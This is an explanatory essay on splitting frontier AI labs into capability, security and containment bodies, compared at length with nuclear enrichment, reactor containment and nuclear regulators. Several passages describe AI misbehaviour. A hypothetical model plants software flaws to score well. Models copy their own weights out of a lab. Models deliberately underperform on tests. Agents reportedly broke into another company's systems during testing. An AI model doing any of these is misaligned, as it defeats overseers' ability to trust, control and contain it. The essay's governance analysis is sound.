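# Splitting frontier AI labs into capability, security and containment organisations, and the analogy with nuclear fuel and reactor containment

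## What it would mean to split a frontier lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability available. Each does both capability work, which makes models able to do more, and safety work, which is meant to keep them from causing serious harm. Splitting a lab would mean moving some or all of its safety work to separate organisations. The most natural parts to move are security, which guards models against theft and intrusion, and containment, which limits what a model can access. Some writers support the idea by comparing model building with uranium enrichment and safety work with reactor containment.

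The frontier moves as training runs get larger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defined it as training runs that were larger than any yet carried out, which at the time meant 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that might also threaten national or international security. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to complete that many. Very few companies can buy enough chips to do it in months, so a plan to split "the labs" concerns a handful of firms.

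### From training to release

A lab trains a model by running a program over a very large collection of text, code and images on many thousands of chips. The program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the next guess slightly better. These numbers are called weights, and anyone who copies them at the end of training has the model. Further rounds of training teach the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. People or other programs grade its work, and the training program adjusts the weights to make work that earns good grades more likely. Much of alignment, the attempt to give the model the aims its developers intend, happens at this stage because the grades shape the model's aims.

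Security has to start before training ends, because the code and partly trained weights are already worth stealing. Containment starts to matter once the model can run programs or send messages, which in many labs also happens well before the end of training.

A lab's staff get a new model before its public release and use it to help build the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, estimated the resulting capability gap from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees scored on average about 5 points higher on a capability index than Anthropic's public models. Safeguards can be weaker before release. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards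 have not been deployed". An outside body that inspected models only at release would miss this period of internal use.

The labs have started to write their own rules for the interval. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training of the company's newest model by at least six weeks so that it would meet safety standards. According to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcements, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after a frontier-advancing model finishes training before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants regulators to require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI had published its own safety framework for the whole life of a model on 18 November. When the wait is voluntary, the company that would gain from shortening it also decides how long it lasts, which is a small example of the problem that splitting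 would address.

The policy writer Dean Ball, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), points out that a lab recovers much of a model's training cost from sales in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week that release is delayed reduces what it earns back. Some models may never be released. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones at all. If a lab did keep its best model for internal use, whoever guarded that model would have to work inside the building.

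### Alignment, security and containment

Capability work and safety work are easy to tell apart in clear cases. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, classes a language model's knowledge of nuclear physics as a capability and its refusal to explain in detail how to build a bomb as a safety mitigation. The proceedings treat the two as different streams of research and note that commercial labs are often willing to publish safety work. But plenty of work falls in between, so no division of a lab will sort every task cleanly. Training a model to follow instructions closely, for example, makes it both better behaved and a better product.

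Within safety work, alignment means making a model pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, describes the problem as how to give AI systems "the right behavioural dispositions". In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a household robot that finds the children hungry and the fridge empty, and puts the cat in the oven. This failure happens without a hacker or a broken part, because the robot is pursuing its aim of feeding the children but lacks the human values that concern cats. As a remedy, Russell was then working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. If someone grinds coffee beans every morning and then looks happy, the machine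 would infer that they probably want coffee.

Security means protecting models, code and computers from theft, tampering and intrusion, by people or by other AI systems. The most valuable target is the model's weights. Someone who steals them gets the model without the chips or months of work needed to make it, and can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds the lab's algorithmic secrets as a target, and describes a less familiar threat, that a model working inside the company might try to copy itself out.

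Containment means limiting what a model can reach and affect, so that harm stays bounded even if the model is not aligned. The crudest form is an air-gapped computer, which has no connection to any outside network. Gentler forms give the model a few permissions, log what it does and stop it when it does something odd. The same equipment can serve both security and containment. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the rooms where American agencies handle highly classified material, which keep spies out with thick concrete walls, armed guards, air-gapped computers and a ban on phones and even fitness trackers. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, wants air-gapped data centres for nearly the opposite reason, which is to keep the results inside while researchers push models to their limits to see whether they become deceptive or start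 to seek power.

To see how capability, security and containment differ, suppose a lab has trained a model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software, and the lab wants to use it to repair them.

A thief might copy the weights of a model that was aligned, in the sense that it repaired software and refused to attack anyone while the lab ran it. The thief could then retrain the copy and use it to attack hospitals. Security would have failed, and the lab's containment would no longer help, because the copy would run on the thief's computers without the lab's restrictions.

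Now suppose nobody steals anything, but training has gone subtly wrong. The lab graded the model on how many flaws it found, and the model learned to plant flaws so that it could find them. Alignment has failed, but the model runs on a sealed computer with copies of test files, so containment limits the damage to some spoiled copies. Containment also depends on the lab's practices, however, because the repaired software is useless until someone takes it off the sealed computer, and a planted flaw can go out with it.

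Finally, suppose the model is aligned and runs on an open machine, with access to the internet, the company's email and its customers' systems. Nothing bad happens, but only the model's alignment prevents harm, and the lab may not know how reliable that alignment is. If the lab were mistaken about the model's aims, or if an outsider tricked the model, nothing would limit the harm. The open machine also makes the model easier to steal.

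Some incidents would be both containment failures and security breaches, such as a misaligned model copying its own weights to a computer abroad. If separate organisations handled containment and security, they would have to agree in advance which of them should raise the alarm.

### The proposal and the questions inside it

In its fullest form, the proposal would let a company train models but give custody of them to other organisations. One would hold the weights and defend the computers. Another would decide what a model may connect to, monitor it as it runs, and shut it down if necessary. Alignment fits this scheme badly because so much of it happens during training that most of it would presumably stay with the company.

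People who talk about splitting the labs may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not commit them to an answer to the others.

Separation here means giving safety work to people who do not answer to those doing capability work, whether they sit in another team, in another organisation or under another owner. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a June 2025 essay, Joe Rogero says he thinks that people who join a lab to do only safety research have misread the lab's priorities and incentives. Whom safety staff answer to matters more than where they work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body would be outside all three companies but could still answer to them.

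Making security and containment specialities with their own organisations is a matter of expertise and division of labour, and one can support it without taking a view on who reports to whom. RAND, an American research institute, treats the security of frontier labs as a field in its own right and reviewed seven compliance regimes for lessons, including some from the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. A lab could apply all of those lessons with its own staff. It could also hire a security firm and keep the power to dismiss it, which would give it specialists but no separation. An independent institute with a general brief for safety would be separate but not especially specialised. Russell expected even alignment to become a trade of sorts, and told Quanta Magazine that he saw no way around "a values industry". A few outside groups already do parts of the containment work.

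Whether there should be one safety-focused developer or many is a separate question from who should secure and contain their models. A safety-focused developer is a lab that builds frontier models and gives safety as its reason for doing so. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI development founded OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that the founders of each presented their lab as the one the public could trust. They judge that the market then drew both companies into protecting investors' money. Someone who agrees could still want either a single public developer that does all its safety work in house or a dozen private ones that share an independent containment service.

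### Where the idea came from

The proposal would undo an arrangement that arose partly because people worried about AI kept founding AI companies. Some hoped that a careful lab in the lead could take its time. In 2022, when the field was much smaller, two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two largest capability companies. This made sense to people who saw building and aligning a model as one job, but much less to those who thought that nobody yet knew how to align a very capable model and that the best hope was to delay building one.

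The version of the argument that contrasts enrichment with containment has no single author, and one of its oldest components, a comparison with nuclear fusion, favours keeping the work together. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, asked AI researchers to stop aiming at pure intelligence and aim at intelligence provably aligned with human values. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a note from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reports Russell's comparison, which was that alignment should be part of AI research as containment is part of fusion research. Containment holds the hot fuel together in a fusion machine, and the reaction can't be sustained without it, so a fusion laboratory can hardly leave it to somebody else. By the following year, Russell was presenting containment and value alignment as research problems in their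 own right, in a lecture that Krakovna (2015) announced in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

The enrichment half of the analogy came from people interested in regulating chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared training to enrichment and a chip to a centrifuge, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) made a similar comparison. Both focused on physical inputs, which a government can count. By 2025 the wider comparison between AI and nuclear technology was common enough to merit a literature review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

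A blog post of 20 April 2026 applies both enrichment and containment to AI. Neufeld (2026) calls data the ore, computing power the centrifuge and the model the enriched output, and complains that businesses are building that output into their operations "with almost no containment strategy". The post is concerned with companies that use models, and it describes a slow accident in which a model distorts a pricing rule without anyone noticing and other systems copy the error for weeks. It does not propose any separate organisations. The claim that one organisation should handle enrichment and another containment has to be put together from several writers, most of whom were arguing for something else.

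## How the nuclear industry divides fuel, reactors and safety

Specialist companies enrich uranium for the nuclear industry, but containment is not a separate business. The containment building is part of the reactor's design, and the holder of the operating licence is responsible for the reactor's safety. The industry does separate some jobs for safety, mainly by keeping the people who inspect plants apart from those who run or promote them.

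### From ore to waste

Uranium is about as common in the ground as tin. Mining companies extract it, chiefly in Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia, from ore that contains between 0.03% and 20% uranium, according to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a brochure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A mill, usually close to the mine, crushes the ore and extracts a powder known as yellowcake. A conversion plant then turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures.

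Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the kind whose atoms split and release energy in a reactor. Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. To raise the share, an enrichment plant feeds the uranium gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the middle. One centrifuge separates them only a little, so the plant passes the gas through many in turn.

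Four companies have nearly all of the world's uranium enrichment capacity. *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts their 2022 shares at 44% for Russia's Rosatom, 29% for Urenco, 14% for China's CNNC and 12% for France's Orano. The British and Dutch governments own Urenco together with two German power companies. Enrichers mostly sell a service. A power company buys natural uranium, sends it to the enricher and gets back a smaller quantity of enriched uranium. The contract fixes how much natural uranium the power company must supply. If the enricher runs its centrifuges harder than the contract assumes, it needs less uranium and can sell what is left over. Power companies have begun to bargain for a share of the gain.

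A fuel fabricator turns the enriched gas into a solid oxide, presses it into pellets about a centimetre wide, bakes them at over 1,400°C and packs them into long metal tubes. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, fabricators make bundles of these tubes for particular types of reactor. They therefore work more closely with reactor designers than enrichers do. One American fabricator, Global Nuclear Fuel-Americas, belongs to the reactor maker GE Hitachi.

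The utility keeps the fuel in its reactor for three to six years, replacing about a quarter of it each year. Used fuel comes out hot and very radioactive, and spends its first few years under water. Some countries then reprocess it to recover the uranium and plutonium, while others treat all of it as waste. The last step is burial in deep, stable rock. In Finland, the companies that run the reactors jointly own the waste company, Posiva, whereas American law makes the federal government responsible for disposal.

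### Why governments control enrichers separately

The main danger at an enrichment plant is that somebody could use the same machines to make material for a bomb. Weapons need uranium with about 90% uranium-235, compared with 4.5% in a typical fuel rod, but enriching it from 4.5% to 90% takes much less effort than one would expect from the percentages.

The industry measures that effort in separative work units. An enrichment plant takes in a quantity of feed, F, and divides it into a quantity of enriched product, P, and a quantity of depleted leftovers, T, known as tails. If the fractions of uranium-235 in the three are f, p and t, the separative work W, as set out in SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*, is:

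W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x) / x)

The function V measures how separated a mixture is. It is zero when the two kinds of uranium are present in equal amounts and grows as the mixture gets closer to being purely one kind. The formula adds up the value of what comes out and subtracts the value of what went in. If quantities are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units.

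To make 1 kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, leaving tails of 0.25%, a plant needs about 195 kilograms of feed and 208 units of work. Suppose it goes by way of reactor fuel. It first makes about 23.6 kilograms at 4.5%, which takes 6.9 units per kilogram, or 162 units in all. Raising that material to 90% takes only another 46 units. So about 78% of the effort is already behind it at 4.5%. (This assumes that the second stage leaves uranium of natural concentration, which goes back in as feed. If the second stage strips its leftovers down to 0.25% as well, the share is nearer 70%.)

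This is because enrichment consists largely of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 4.5% contains about 21, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms and has much less material left to process.

A country that can enrich fuel for its own reactors has most of what it needs to enrich uranium for weapons. The World Nuclear Association estimates that enriching a year's fuel for a typical large reactor takes about 140,000 separative work units. By the formula for separative work, the same effort could instead produce about 670 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%.

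This is why governments and the IAEA supervise enrichers separately from reactors. IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts material. Licences cap the level of enrichment, and American regulators had to approve an amendment before Urenco's plant in New Mexico could raise its limit from 5% to 5.5%. Ownership arrangements also limit access to the technology. Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, had French, Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian owners, but the foreign partners were entitled only to a share of the product and had no access to the machinery. Urenco likewise keeps its centrifuge technology from the governments that host its plants.

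### The containment building and the other barriers

A reactor poses a different danger. Splitting uranium atoms leaves intensely radioactive fragments that keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Without cooling, the fuel can melt even after the reactor has shut down.

Several barriers stand between these fragments and the outside world. The ceramic pellets trap most of them, and the metal tube around the pellets, the cladding, keeps the rest out of the cooling water. The core sits in a thick steel pressure vessel. The containment building, a gas-tight shell that is usually a dome of concrete and steel, surrounds the vessel and its main pipes. It is meant to hold in whatever gets past the other barriers.

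Engineers design a containment building for the particular reactor inside it. If a large pipe breaks, the hot, pressurised water turns to steam almost at once, and the building must be big and strong enough to hold that steam. Pipes and cables also pass through the building's walls, and valves must close the pipes quickly in an accident. To be sure the building will hold, its designers need to know the reactor's power, its volume of water and the layout of its pipes.

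The IAEA calls the wider approach defence in depth. Its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) describes this as mainly a series of independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone was harmed. Good management, a sensible site and emergency procedures count towards it, as well as steel and concrete. The protection depends on the levels being independent, as simple arithmetic shows.

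Suppose a reactor has three barriers, each of which fails in 1 accident out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of accidents, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from something that defeats all three at once, such as a flood or a shared design flaw. These common-cause failures happen in 0.1 × 0.01 of accidents, or 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and coincide in less than 1 in a million accidents, so the total stays at about 1 in 1,000.

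A modest amount of dependence has made complete failure a thousand times more likely. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly change that probability, but halving the share of failures that have a common cause would halve it. The common cause can also be human. Two pumps from different manufacturers are not fully independent if the same overworked crew maintains both. For this reason, the IAEA's principles include protection against any single "technical, human or organizational failure".

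### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The three best-known reactor accidents tested these barriers in quite different ways.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the equipment that removes heat from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as intended. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. Unaware of the leak, the staff turned off the main coolant pumps because the pumps were vibrating, and cut back the emergency cooling water because one tank seemed too full. About half of the core melted.

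A single gap in the operators' knowledge had led them to disable two cooling systems, a common-cause failure due to human error. But the containment building did not depend on the operators understanding the valve, and its walls held. The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. After the accident, the NRC still tightened its requirements for closing off containment buildings.

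On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the test team regarded this as an electrical matter and did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for the reactor's operation and safety. The operators switched off the emergency cooling system, bypassed an automatic shutdown and left only six to eight control rods in the core, although a standing order required at least 30. At low power, this type of reactor was dangerously unstable because extra steam increased fission, which produced more steam. Power surged to perhaps 100 times the normal level, and two explosions destroyed the reactor.

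Chernobyl lacked a standard containment building. It had only a limited system that enclosed part of the reactor and its cooling equipment, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that the core released all its xenon, about half its iodine and caesium, and at least 5% of its other radioactive material. Thirty people died within months, and the authorities moved about 115,000 people out of the worst-affected areas in 1986 and another 220,000 later. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, attributes the escape of radioactive material to the lack of a containment building in *Chernobyl Accident and Its Consequences*. Such a building would surely have helped, but the explosion dislodged the reactor's 1,000-tonne cover, and an ordinary containment building might not have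 survived that intact.

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on the coast of Japan, did have containment. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and then a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors had shut down safely, but they lost their cooling and their cores melted. The containment structures leaked because they could not withstand the rising heat and pressure. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel cladding exploded in the buildings around the containment structures.

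Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 7, the top of the international scale and the same rating as Chernobyl, although much less radioactive material escaped. Three Mile Island is rated 5. The Fukushima reactors had several layers of protection, but nearly all of the active ones needed electricity, and a single wave cut off the supply. A containment building can hold radioactive material for a long time if operators can keep removing the heat, but it cannot hold it indefinitely without cooling.

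### The accident at a fuel plant

The Tokaimura accident of 30 September 1999 happened in a small Japanese plant that prepared fuel, not in a reactor. The company, JCO, was making a batch for an experimental reactor from uranium enriched to 18.8%, several times the level its workers usually handled. If enough uranium of this kind collects in a compact space, a chain reaction starts by itself. The plant guarded against this with a limit of 2.4 kilograms per batch and a narrow column whose shape let neutrons escape before splitting more atoms.

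JCO's workers had stopped using this equipment as the regulator intended. They dissolved the uranium in steel buckets and, to save time, poured seven batches directly into a wide tank. When the tank held about 16 kilograms of uranium, a chain reaction began and lasted about 20 hours. Water in a jacket around the tank helped sustain the reaction by reflecting neutrons back into the uranium, and the reaction stopped only after emergency workers drained the jacket. Two of the three workers at the tank died. The authorities evacuated 161 people living nearby and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999).

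Very little radioactive material escaped. The building's filters caught most particles, and almost all the harm came from neutrons and gamma rays that passed through the walls. The plant had no containment dome, and its safety depended far more on workers keeping to the batch limit than on having one.

NRC (2000) found that JCO's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved an altered procedure without consulting the company's safety management division. JCO had recently laid off about a third of its workforce under pressure from foreign competitors. Its spokesmen told reporters that the company had not sent the altered procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse to approve it. The workers eventually did something that even the altered procedure did not allow.

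The regulator was poorly placed to notice. Its licensing review had concluded that an accidental chain reaction was impossible, so the plant had no alarm designed to detect one and no place in the national plan for nuclear disasters. Accounts of the inspections differ, but in neither did an inspector see the process at work. The NRC reports that there were no inspections after 1992, while the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* states that the regulator visited twice a year but never while the plant was operating. The NRC's staff, assessing their own agency's rules, judged that these made a similar accident unlikely in the United States and needed no revision.

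### Who answers for safety

JCO was responsible for its own negligence, even though the regulator had also failed. The first of the IAEA's safety principles places the prime responsibility on the person or organisation that runs a facility. The operator needs a licence, and once licensed, it cannot delegate this responsibility. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have duties, and a regulator must approve the safety measures before construction starts. But the licensee itself must train its staff, maintain safe procedures, control its radioactive material and check that the design is adequate.

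The utility is normally the licensee for a reactor. It can buy the containment building from a reactor designer and a construction company, and pay specialists to test it for leaks, but it can't transfer its duty to keep the public safe to any of them. No separate company is responsible for containment in the way that Urenco is responsible for enriching uranium. This makes practical sense because a utility can order enriched uranium by weight and enrichment level and have it delivered in a cylinder, whereas a containment building works only together with the valves, pumps and people of a particular plant.

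An enricher or fuel fabricator is likewise responsible for its own site. After the Tokaimura accident, Japan's nuclear insurers expected to pay 1 billion yen of an estimated 13 billion yen in liabilities, and the rest fell to JCO or its parent company. The government revoked JCO's licence.

Making an operator responsible for safety achieves little if the operator lacks the information it needs. A 1991 Soviet report, summarised by the World Nuclear Association, found that nobody had told the organisation running Chernobyl how dangerous its reactor was at low power, or how much safety depended on keeping enough control rods in the core. The IAEA adds that important weaknesses had been known long before the accident and that the responsible organisations had failed to correct them. Different organisations designed and ran the reactor, and knowledge that the operators badly needed did not reach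 them.

The IAEA likewise wants plants to design safety and security together, so that neither compromises the other. For example, a heavy locked door may keep a saboteur out of a control room but may also delay a fire crew. Somebody has to be able to weigh safety against security, and in the IAEA's scheme that is the licensee's management.

### Separating the overseers

The best-known organisational split in nuclear history divided a government agency but not the reactor operators. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The commission also made the country's nuclear weapons. During the 1960s, critics increasingly complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation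 belonged in different agencies.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the two successor agencies, dates the actual separation to 19 January 1975. On that day the NRC took over civilian regulation and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the rest, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. Weapons plants were a large exception. The NRC received no general authority over them, and the department that made the weapons remained largely responsible for overseeing their manufacture.

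In a blog post almost 40 years later, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The agency is not a neutral judge of its own founding, and a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down four years after the NRC opened. The split gave the United States a regulator that no longer had to promote the industry, but it could not by itself ensure that the regulator knew which risks to look for. After 1979, the NRC focused much more on operator training and on how small equipment failures combine into large accidents.

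Japan took longer to make a similar change. After Tokaimura, according to a summary from the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee, it amended its nuclear regulation law and passed a special law on emergency preparedness. But in 2001 it put its main nuclear safety agency inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and the agency was still there when the tsunami struck Fukushima. The following year Japan abolished the agency and set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The IAEA's principles now treat this kind of independence as necessary in every country, even where the government owns the reactors. In that case, the operators must be separate from the branch of government that regulates them. The IAEA itself combines promotion and oversight to some extent. Its statute commits it to expanding the peaceful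 use of atomic energy, and its inspectors check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

An independent regulator can be too far from a plant to know what happens there. The United States authorised a programme of resident inspectors in 1977 and expanded it after Three Mile Island. At least two NRC inspectors now live near each nuclear power plant and work only on that plant. They can watch the staff every day and check whether they follow the written procedures. Nobody outside JCO was doing this at Tokaimura. The inspectors remain employees of the NRC, and the utility still runs the reactor.

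The industry also monitors itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 in response to Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates plants using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities, who know the work and may spot bad habits that a government inspector would miss. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because a serious accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them. INPO gives its evaluations to the plant's management and generally does not publish them, which encourages candour but leaves outsiders unable to judge how strict it is. INPO also cannot take away a licence. If a utility ignores its advice, the NRC has the power to shut the reactor down.

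## What the comparison with nuclear fuel and containment is used to argue

The comparison appeals to people who worry about AI labs because it is simple, with some people making a dangerous material and others keeping it from hurting anyone. It appeals to them even though nobody in the nuclear industry sells containment the way Urenco sells uranium enrichment. How well the comparison fits depends on what each nuclear part stands for in AI.

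### What stands for what

In the version of the analogy that best suits a divided lab, chips correspond to centrifuges and the model's weights to enriched material. Training takes a great deal of computation, as enrichment takes a great deal of separative work. The reactor is the deployment environment, meaning the computers on which the model runs, the tools and accounts it can use, and the people who give it tasks. The containment building is anything that limits the model's effects outside that environment, such as a restricted network or a monitor that can stop the model.

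Other writers compare chips to the uranium or plutonium itself. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found several examples among the 43 works she reviewed for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. These writers want governments to control chips as they control bomb material. One such plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would keep advanced hardware from countries that refuse to join. Comparing chips to uranium implies guarding the supply of chips, but it offers little guidance about a finished model. A containment organisation has something to contain only if chips are compared to centrifuges instead, because the model is then the thing to guard.

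Even that version is imprecise in places. Unlike reactor fuel, a model isn't used up by running it. A company can also run thousands of copies at once, each in a different setting, so "the reactor" corresponds to many deployments rather than one building under one dome.

Put together from its scattered parts, the argument for dividing a lab along these lines has four premises:

1. A frontier model is a concentrated hazard, and a lab produces it in a distinct step.
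2. After that step, the lab can hand the hazard over to somebody else.
3. Containing the hazard is a speciality, and an organisation that does nothing else will do it best.
4. Containment of the kind that holds against heat and pressure will also hold against a system that can plan.

### A concentrated hazard made in a distinct step

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can get, so whoever controls those materials can decide who has a reactor or a bomb. They think AI has no input that can be controlled this way. They describe the international system for nuclear materials as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot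 get elsewhere.

Horowitz and Kahn grant that computing power is the AI input most like nuclear fuel. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. NVIDIA dominates chip design. Supporters of chip controls argue that this supply chain is short and physical, unlike data or code. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control appears in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors might be able to check on AI about as well as they have checked on nuclear weapons, if they focus on hardware and governments develop the methods early. Horowitz and Kahn are unconvinced. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China, expect that Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and note that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

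This is a good reason to doubt that powerful AI can be kept from other countries, but it is a weaker argument against dividing a lab. A government that divided the work of OpenAI or Anthropic would not need to stop others from training models. It would only need to know which models those companies were training, and a frontier training run occupies many thousands of chips for months. The objection is stronger if a rival without containment catches up quickly, because the contained models would then be only a small part of the danger. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models close behind the leaders may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. By late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights were only some months behind.

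It is less clear whether a lab makes its model in a distinct step. Enrichment ends when the plant fills a cylinder with uranium at a known enrichment level, which stays the same unless somebody puts the uranium through centrifuges again. A lab may keep training a model long after the main run. A finished model can also do more when somebody gives it better tools or sets several copies to work together, even if its weights stay the same. A custodian that received a model would have to reassess it after every such change.

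AI models also have no measure equivalent to the percentage of uranium-235. An inspector can measure that percentage from a sample without knowing who made the uranium or how, and physics determines much of what the uranium can be used for. For example, nobody can make a bomb from uranium at 4.5%, however much they have.

The best-known threshold for AI, 10²⁶ operations, measures the effort that went into a model, so its nuclear counterpart is separative work. A formula gives the result of a given amount of separative work once the feed and the tails are known. The relationship between computation and ability in AI models changes whenever somebody finds a better way to train, so a fixed limit comes to permit more capable models. If improved methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then three years after a government set a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a lab that obeyed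 it could build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the limit was set.

Test scores come closer to measuring a model's capability directly, but they depend on which test the examiners chose, which tools they gave the model and how hard they tried to get it to perform well. Unlike uranium, a model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

In a related point about strategy, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A regulator therefore has no natural line at which a custodian should take over, but regulators often set limits on continuous scales. The 5% limit in an enrichment plant's licence, for example, was a choice, and is far below the level needed for weapons.

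### Handing the hazard over

A cylinder of enriched uranium is nearly inert, but enough of the material in the wrong container will start a chain reaction, as happened at Tokaimura. A fuel plant can prevent this with fairly simple rules about quantities and shapes, and then ship the material to a customer.

A model can act before its lab releases it. Labs train a model to carry out long tasks by letting it attempt them, which involves running programs, opening files and sending commands. Each attempt is a small deployment of a model whose abilities nobody has yet assessed. Testers then give it harder problems to find out what it can do. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

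Containment therefore has to be in place during training, the stage that corresponds to enrichment, as if uranium could start a chain reaction inside the centrifuge. A separate containment organisation must then run the training computers or at least supervise them. The two companies would have to divide responsibility during the training run, instead of one handing the model to the other at the end.

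Another difficulty with the comparison is that model weights can be copied. An enricher that ships uranium no longer has it. The feed must equal the product plus the tails (F = P + T), so an inspector who finds less material than the records show knows that something has gone wrong. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A lab that hands over its weights still has the model until it deletes every copy, and it would struggle to prove that it had done so. According to Hatz's summary, even the 2024 report on computing power that compared chips with centrifuges treats the release of trained weights as a danger that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

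The lab would also have good reason to keep a copy, because it uses its current models to help build the next ones. A fuel supplier doesn't need last year's fuel to make this year's.

Even perfect custody of a model's weights would also fail to protect what the lab's staff know about how to build another. The philosopher Toby Ord, another of the writers in Hatz's review, studied secrecy in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got its secrets despite its security. Ord concludes that even a lab with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind.

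A handover is still possible. A custodian could hold the weights from the first day of training and let the lab's researchers send in instructions without taking a copy. But the two organisations would have to work together daily, whereas a buyer can order uranium by specifying its weight and enrichment percentage.

### Containment as a speciality

Stuart Russell has compared AI safety with nuclear containment for years, chiefly to argue that the people who build AI must make it controllable. He used fusion for the comparison in 2014 and ordinary nuclear power on the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2023. He said on the podcast that developing AI as capable as people without knowing how to keep control of it would be like failing to work out how to keep a nuclear reaction inside the reactor and deciding to generate energy from "uncontained explosions" instead.

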